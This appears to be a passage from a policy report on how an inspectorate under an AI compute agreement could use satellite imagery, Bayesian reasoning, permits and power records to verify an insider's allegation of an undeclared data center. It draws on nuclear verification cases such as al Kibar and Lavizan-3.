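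Kelevitch warns that a country that owns satellites still depends on other countries. Turkey's sharpest optical satellite, Göktürk-1, came from European manufacturers, and Pakistan has launched all its recent ones from China. An inspectorate would also need someone to build and launch its satellite, and probably a government to license it. But this dependence is greatest before launch. Kelevitch acknowledges that the United Arab Emirates controls the tasking of its Foresight satellites and that the United States can't switch them off. If the inspectorate also had its own ground stations, preferably in several countries, it could keep taking images even if every company refused to supply them.

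An inspectorate's own satellite would still be a single source, and an accused government could say the inspectors had forged the pictures. The satellite would be most useful as a backup for commercial images, and perhaps as a deterrent, since withholding images is less attractive if inspectors can take their own.

Finally, the agreement itself could forbid interference, as arms control treaties have done. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, such as spy satellites, or impede them through deliberate concealment. New START, which expired in February 2026, had similar clauses. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes a similar approach. It "empowers and accommodates states' information gathering efforts" and particularly supports independent verification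 by the United States and China.

Clauses like those in the 1972 treaty protect the other side's satellites, so they wouldn't clearly stop a government from asking a company in its own country not to sell images to an inspectorate. An AI agreement would need to say that no party may order, ask or pay a provider to withhold images from the inspectorate, or get an ally to do so. It should also prohibit buying up all of a satellite's capacity.

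Governments are unlikely to accept such a rule without an exception for war. A narrow exception could allow a delay of up to 14 days, as long as the inspectorate is told which area and dates are affected and the satellites keep taking its images. Two weeks would be long enough to address the targeting problem as Lair describes it, and the owner of a data center could do little in that time to hide a hall and a substation. A government at war might break the rule anyway, but it would then have to explain to the other parties why it needed longer.

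## What a match, a mismatch or an empty site proves about the allegation

If the inspectors' October images in the invented case all show the hall, the substation and 80 chillers, they don't by themselves prove that the insider told the truth. Inspectors must separately determine whether the submitted image is genuine, whether the facility exists, and whether the allegation is true. The answers can differ. For example, the picture of the damaged American base in Bahrain was fake, but the base exists and Iran had attacked it.

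The insider alleges that somebody is running an undeclared 100 MW data center for AI. Inspectors can check their own list in minutes to find out whether the site was declared. Confirming that it is used for AI is much harder, because satellite images can't show the chips.

### Four possible results

| New images show | Is the submitted image genuine? | Does the facility exist? | Is the allegation true? |
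|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as described | Probably, but someone could have faked a picture of a real building | The building does | Undecided |
| A building, but details differ | Doubtful, unless the site has changed | Some building does | Undecided |
| Empty ground | No, or it shows another place | Not at these coordinates | Much less likely |
| Nothing usable | Unknown | Unknown | As likely as before |

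After a full match, inspectors can rely on their own image instead of the submitted one. Whether the submitted image was genuine still matters for judging the insider, because someone who faked a picture of a real building may also have lied about what is inside.

If details differ, inspectors should ask which of them the owner could have changed since March. If the new images show 60 chillers instead of the alleged 80, the owner could have removed 20 in seven months, or the insider may have exaggerated. Sixty chillers would still imply a facility of about 75 MW with room for some 54,000 H100s, more than three thousand times the draft treaty's limit, so the site would remain almost as important even though the discrepancy casts doubt on the insider. A hall that is 50 m too short is harder to explain, because owners rarely shorten a building. Inspectors can also check the hall's length in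 archived Sentinel-2 images, where 50 m spans five pixels.

An empty site may only mean that the coordinates are wrong. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which used satellite and aerial images to check the locations of known American sites, warns that a data center's address may belong to another building on the same campus. Inspectors should therefore search the rest of the 25 km² they paid for. If they find nothing, and the roughly 44 clear archived images show crops growing at the coordinates, no hall stood there in March either.

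If clouds spoil every image, the allegation is as likely as it was before, because the weather doesn't depend on the insider's honesty. If the suspected government asked for the images to be withheld, that is slightly more suspicious, but governments have many other reasons to ask. Inspectors should record either case as "not checked", because a reader could take "not confirmed" to mean that they had looked and found nothing.

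### False stories about real buildings

The main gap in the procedure is that a liar doesn't need to forge anything. The liar can buy a genuine image of a lawful building, such as a cryptocurrency mine or a bank's data center with no AI chips, and claim that the building is secretly used to train AI models. Images from every other satellite will then show the same building, substation and cooling equipment. An honest insider can make the same false claim by mistake, since an electrician may know how much power a hall draws without knowing what its computers are calculating.

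An inspection can contradict an allegation even when the satellite images behind it are genuine. In *Applying New Tools to Nonproliferation*, Lewis describes how American satellites photographed a large underground construction project at Kumchang-ri in North Korea in 1998. The unit building it had also dug the tunnels at the country's nuclear research center, and some analysts concluded that it might be a secret reactor. Somebody leaked the suspicion to the *New York Times* before the intelligence agencies had reached a judgment. When North Korea let an American team in, the team found the site unsuitable for either a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. By then, the dispute had used up months that the Clinton administration later needed for a missile agreement.

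In the second case, in early 2015, an exiled opposition group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran accused Iran of enriching uranium deep under a site in Tehran. A company called Matiran processed passports and identity cards at the site. The group presented a satellite image of the site and a photograph of a heavy door, which it said was lined with lead to contain radiation. *The Lavizan-3 Site* (Baxter, 2015) analyzed the claim within days.

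The company and the building were real. But Lewis found 30 images of the site in Google Earth, seven of them from the years when Iran had supposedly built the underground halls, and none showed unusual construction or the ventilation or substation that an enrichment plant would need. Outside analysts found the photograph of the door on the website of an Iranian company that makes vault doors. Lewis also contacted a foreign contractor who had uploaded GPS tracks of his trips to the site, and the contractor confirmed that the site made identity documents.

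The archive helped because the story included a large excavation that should have been visible. A false story about a cryptocurrency mine would include nothing that the images could contradict. Inspectors should therefore ask the insider for more details before revealing what they have found, preferably details they can check against shipping or company records. Examples are who supplied the chillers, which contractor wired the hall, or in which month the transformers arrived. Questions about the layout are of limited use because a liar could answer them from a satellite image.

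### Calculating what a match is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. Inspectors list the possible explanations and give each one a prior, which is its probability before the new images arrive. They multiply each prior by the chance of getting the observed result if that explanation is correct, then divide each product by the sum of all the products.

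Suppose there are three explanations, with these hypothetical figures:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a match | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The allegation is true | 40% | 90% | 57% | 11% |
| The site is invented | 30% | 1% | Under 1% | 81% |
| The building is real but the story is false | 30% | 90% | 43% | 8% |

For a true allegation, the calculation after a match is:

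(0.40 × 0.90) ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.36 ÷ 0.633 ≈ 57%

Even a true allegation has less than a 100% chance of a match, because an honest insider may get the coordinates or the number of chillers wrong. The chance for a fabricated allegation is 1% rather than zero because a forger may happen to describe something that is there.

A match makes the allegation more likely to be true only because it practically rules out an invented site. It does not help distinguish a true allegation from a false story about a real building, and the odds between those two stay at 4 to 3 whatever the images show.

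The result therefore depends heavily on the priors:

| Prior: true / invented / false story about a real building | True after a match | True after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 57% | 11% |
| 70% / 15% / 15% | 82% | 30% |
| 10% / 45% / 45% | 18% | 2% |
| 40% / 50% / 10% | 79% | 7% |
| 40% / 10% / 50% | 44% | 21% |

In the last row, a match raises the probability only from 40% to 44%. Successful inspections could themselves lead to this situation, because once liars learn that inspectors order their own images, they will choose real buildings instead of inventing sites, and a match will become less informative each year.

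The example also treats every mismatch alike. Suppose that, for a true allegation or a false story about a real building, the 10% chance of a mismatch splits into 8% for differing details and 2% for empty ground. For an invented site, suppose the chance is 90% for empty ground and 9% for differing details, because a forger may pick a spot where another building stands. With the original priors, finding empty ground lowers the probability that the allegation is true to about 3%, while finding differing details leaves it almost unchanged at 39%. Inspectors who treated the two results the same would reject many true reports because of small errors, such as a miscounted row of chillers.

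Nobody has measured these figures for an AI agreement. Inspectors would have to estimate the priors from how reliable the channel has been and how much the insider seems to know. They should write down their estimates before the images arrive, so that nobody can adjust them later to fit a preferred conclusion.

### Telling data centers from other buildings

A false story about a real building is easiest to tell when inspectors can't distinguish a data center from the buildings around it. There is little evidence on how well they can. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, all between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. That is encouraging for a 100 MW site, but a detection rate doesn't show how often a classifier would mistake a factory for a data center.

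The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious and thinks analysts may be unable to find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. It calls automated detection mainly conceptual for now. An inspectorate with an insider's coordinates has a much easier task, since it only has to judge one building. Standardized designs help analysts recognize the big American cloud companies' sites, but a government that builds in secret has no reason to copy those designs.

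The amount of cooling relative to floor area is probably the best clue. Cooling equipment alone proves little, because 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use the same kind of chillers as small data centers. But the 80 chillers in the invented case could remove 71 to 100 MW of heat from a hall of 25,000 m². That is roughly 3,000 to 4,000 watts per square meter, while an ordinary office needs about 100.

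That leaves heavy industry and cryptocurrency mines. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also use a lot of power around the clock, but they need raw materials, which arrive by truck or train and often pile up in the yard. A cryptocurrency mine is much harder to rule out. Miners can usually tolerate a power cut, so a site without backup generators is somewhat more likely to be a mine. This clue is getting weaker, though. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full load. The insider's image shows no generators, so the inspectors should look for them in the October images.

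The substation can also mislead inspectors because it may serve somebody else, so they should follow the power lines where they can. Even the enclosed substations common in China have cables coming out of the building.

### Decoys, covers and disguised buildings

An owner can also change a building's appearance to hide what it is, as Syria did with a nuclear reactor at al Kibar, near the Euphrates.

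*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American intelligence agencies found the reactor. They had suspected for years that North Korea was helping Syria with a nuclear project, and in 2005 they received indications that the project was in eastern Syria. They searched images of the region and found a large building in a canyon, but couldn't tell what it was for. Syria had covered the reactor hall with a light roof and thin outer walls, which hid its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The building had no power lines, large ventilation system or visible cooling equipment. The only sharp older image showed the building already complete on the outside.

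In the spring of 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with the overhead images, and traced a ventilation duct from an inner room to a window visible from above. After Israel bombed the site that September, Syrian crews worked at night and under tarpaulins to clear it, blew up what remained, and put a new metal building on top. But the demolition exposed heavy concrete structures where the photographs had placed the reactor vessel and heat exchangers.

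Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and the American officials wanted the public to believe their account. The exposed concrete therefore matters because it supported the photographs and came from a different source. An AI inspectorate could combine evidence in the same way, using an insider's photographs to learn what is inside a building and its own images to confirm which building they show. It would need to be more careful than the analysts of 2007, because AI can now generate ground photographs too. The best details to match are those that appear in the inspectorate's new image but not in public ones, such as a recently added duct, since a forger couldn't have copied them from a public image.

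Covers are still in use. In January 2026, satellite images showed new roofs over two damaged buildings at the Isfahan and Natanz nuclear sites, according to the newsletter Moveable Feed's *The Calculation Behind Iran's Nuclear Gambit* (2026). Inspectors can tell from a cover that somebody is working there, but not on what. A data center's chillers would be difficult to cover because they need a constant flow of outside air, and a solid roof would trap their hot exhaust.

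A decoy, by contrast, gives inspectors something to find. A government could build a real hall, fill it with rows of empty metal boxes, have a supposed insider report it, and invite the press to watch the inspectors find no computers. The archive would show real construction, and heaters in the boxes could imitate some of the thermal signs of operation. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a data center's cost, and a decoy needs none of it. A decoy would still be an expensive way to embarrass the inspectors, so they should expect far more false stories about existing buildings than decoys.

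Builders can also hide a data center's purpose through the order of construction, for example by putting up what looks like a warehouse and adding the cooling last. Archived images are the best defense against this. At al Kibar, the builders added false walls after completing the main hall. Near-daily images like Planet's did not exist then, but they might have shown the hall before the walls covered it.

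### Sites that images can miss

An empty scene disproves a claim that a hall stands in a particular field, but not a claim that a government has hidden computers somewhere in the district. Wasil and colleagues note that a determined state could put a data center underground, disguise it as another energy-intensive plant, or divide the computers among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect dividing the computers to become more practical with advances in distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model. A state could also put the computers in an existing building and hardly change its outside.

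Enough chips are unaccounted for to make this a real possibility. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to their owners. They expect further work to account for much of the rest but leave about a million unexplained, many times the number that would fit in the invented hall. Small companies are probably using most of these for ordinary work, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

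How strongly an empty site counts against an insider depends on what the insider claimed. In the invented case, the submitted image shows a large building in the open, so an underground site can't explain why the building isn't there. The insider would have to explain where the image came from.

### When the submitted image is fake

An honest insider may unknowingly pass on a fake image, and someone else may attach one to a true report to discredit it. Inspectors should therefore list every claim in the allegation and ask what evidence besides the image supports each one.

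A fake should still lower inspectors' confidence in the allegation, and by how much depends on how often true allegations include fakes. Suppose an allegation has a 40% chance of being true, and half of all false allegations include a fake image. If only 5% of true allegations do, finding a fake reduces the chance to about 6%. If governments plant fakes so often that 25% of true allegations include one, the chance falls only to 25%. So when a government regularly plants fakes, each one should lower inspectors' confidence less, provided they know it is happening.

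Inspectors can make planting fakes harder by giving each insider a secret code at first contact and asking for it with every later message. If a fake arrives without the code or through another channel, they should file it separately and not count it against the original report. The code wouldn't help if the government had seized the insider's phone or deceived the insider from the start.

Even a 6% chance of a hidden 100 MW data center justifies ordering new images, but an inspection would be hard to justify by that chance alone.

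### What to do next

After a full match, inspectors still need evidence that separates a true allegation from a false story about a real building. Permits are a good start where governments publish them. In the United States, Epoch AI often finds air quality permits that list the number and capacity of a data center's backup generators, and sometimes blueprints and the owner's name. A secret site in a closed country probably has no public permits, so finding none there proves little.

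Power records are more widely useful, because even a secret site needs electricity. In Memphis, the local utility published a satellite image labeled with the capacities of two substations for xAI's Colossus, one of 8 MW and one planned for 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from the size of a third substation that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's announcement. Where utilities publish nothing, a member government might have to get the data through its intelligence services. Customs and financial records could show who bought the chillers or, better still, the chips.

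Several imperfect sources can narrow the estimate of a site's power. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. But power alone can't show that a building is used for AI. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding records of a steady 100 MW load if the allegation is true, and a 30% chance if it is a false story about a real building. Finding them would raise the probability that the allegation is true from 57% to 80%. If the liar had deliberately chosen a 100 MW cryptocurrency mine, the records would fit both explanations equally well and the probability would stay at 57%.

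Inspectors have to enter the building to settle the allegation. Satellite images could not replace access in Iran, where important questions about enriched uranium remained open in November 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. For AI agreements, Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections, short-notice visits like those the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can make. Inspectors could count the chips, check their serial numbers and compare them with the country's declarations. The inspectorate should make its request privately at first, since a leak like the one about Kumchang-ri could do lasting damage even if the building turned out to be harmless.

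If the government refuses an inspection, Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, and that inspectors could presume it hides a more serious one, as in nuclear nonproliferation. Some caution is reasonable, because a government might also refuse to protect an unrelated military secret. If 90% of guilty governments and 50% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 80% to about 88%. Offering to inspect only the hall, with the rest of the compound screened off, would make innocent governments less likely to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt.

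If details differ, inspectors should first search for a sharp archive image from around March and order another from a different operator. They can then ask the insider open questions, such as how many chillers there were and whether anyone has removed equipment, without mentioning the discrepancy. If the site is empty, they should check the coordinates, search the surrounding area, and ask how the insider obtained the picture. If the insider has no good answer, they can close the file on that location but keep any claims that don't depend on it. If no usable image arrives, they should extend the orders, try radar, and set a date for another attempt, since the case may otherwise be forgotten.

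### Recording the finding without exposing the insider

The inspectorate should keep two files, a finding and a source file. The finding, which member governments can read, should rest only on evidence that inspectors obtained themselves. In the invented case, it might state that October images from three operators show a hall of 250 by 100 m with 80 units resembling chillers, that the site is not on the list of declared data centers, and that its use is unknown. The source file should contain the allegation, the submitted image and all correspondence, and access to it should be as restricted as access to the image orders.

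Inspectors should not publish the submitted image, even if it is genuine, because the owner may know exactly which employees had it. Small details can be just as dangerous, including the insider's figure of 100 MW if only a dozen people knew it. In the Matiran investigation, the contractor who helped Lewis had withheld his employer and address, but Lewis worked out his address, hobbies and marital status from social media and other public information. Lewis kept most of this to himself and published only the initials SK. A government looking for an informant would have far more data and no reason to be discreet.

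The timing of an inspection can also expose an insider, so the inspectorate could visit several sites in the same month, some of them chosen at random. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with employees. These would also help conceal the insider if inspectors asked everyone in the same role the same questions.

The finding should answer the three questions separately and give a level of confidence for each, so that offices that later receive the file don't take "the submitted image was fake" to mean "the allegation was false". It should also name the evidence that would change the conclusion, because inspectors may need to reopen the case years later if a new witness comes forward or a provider releases images it had withheld.
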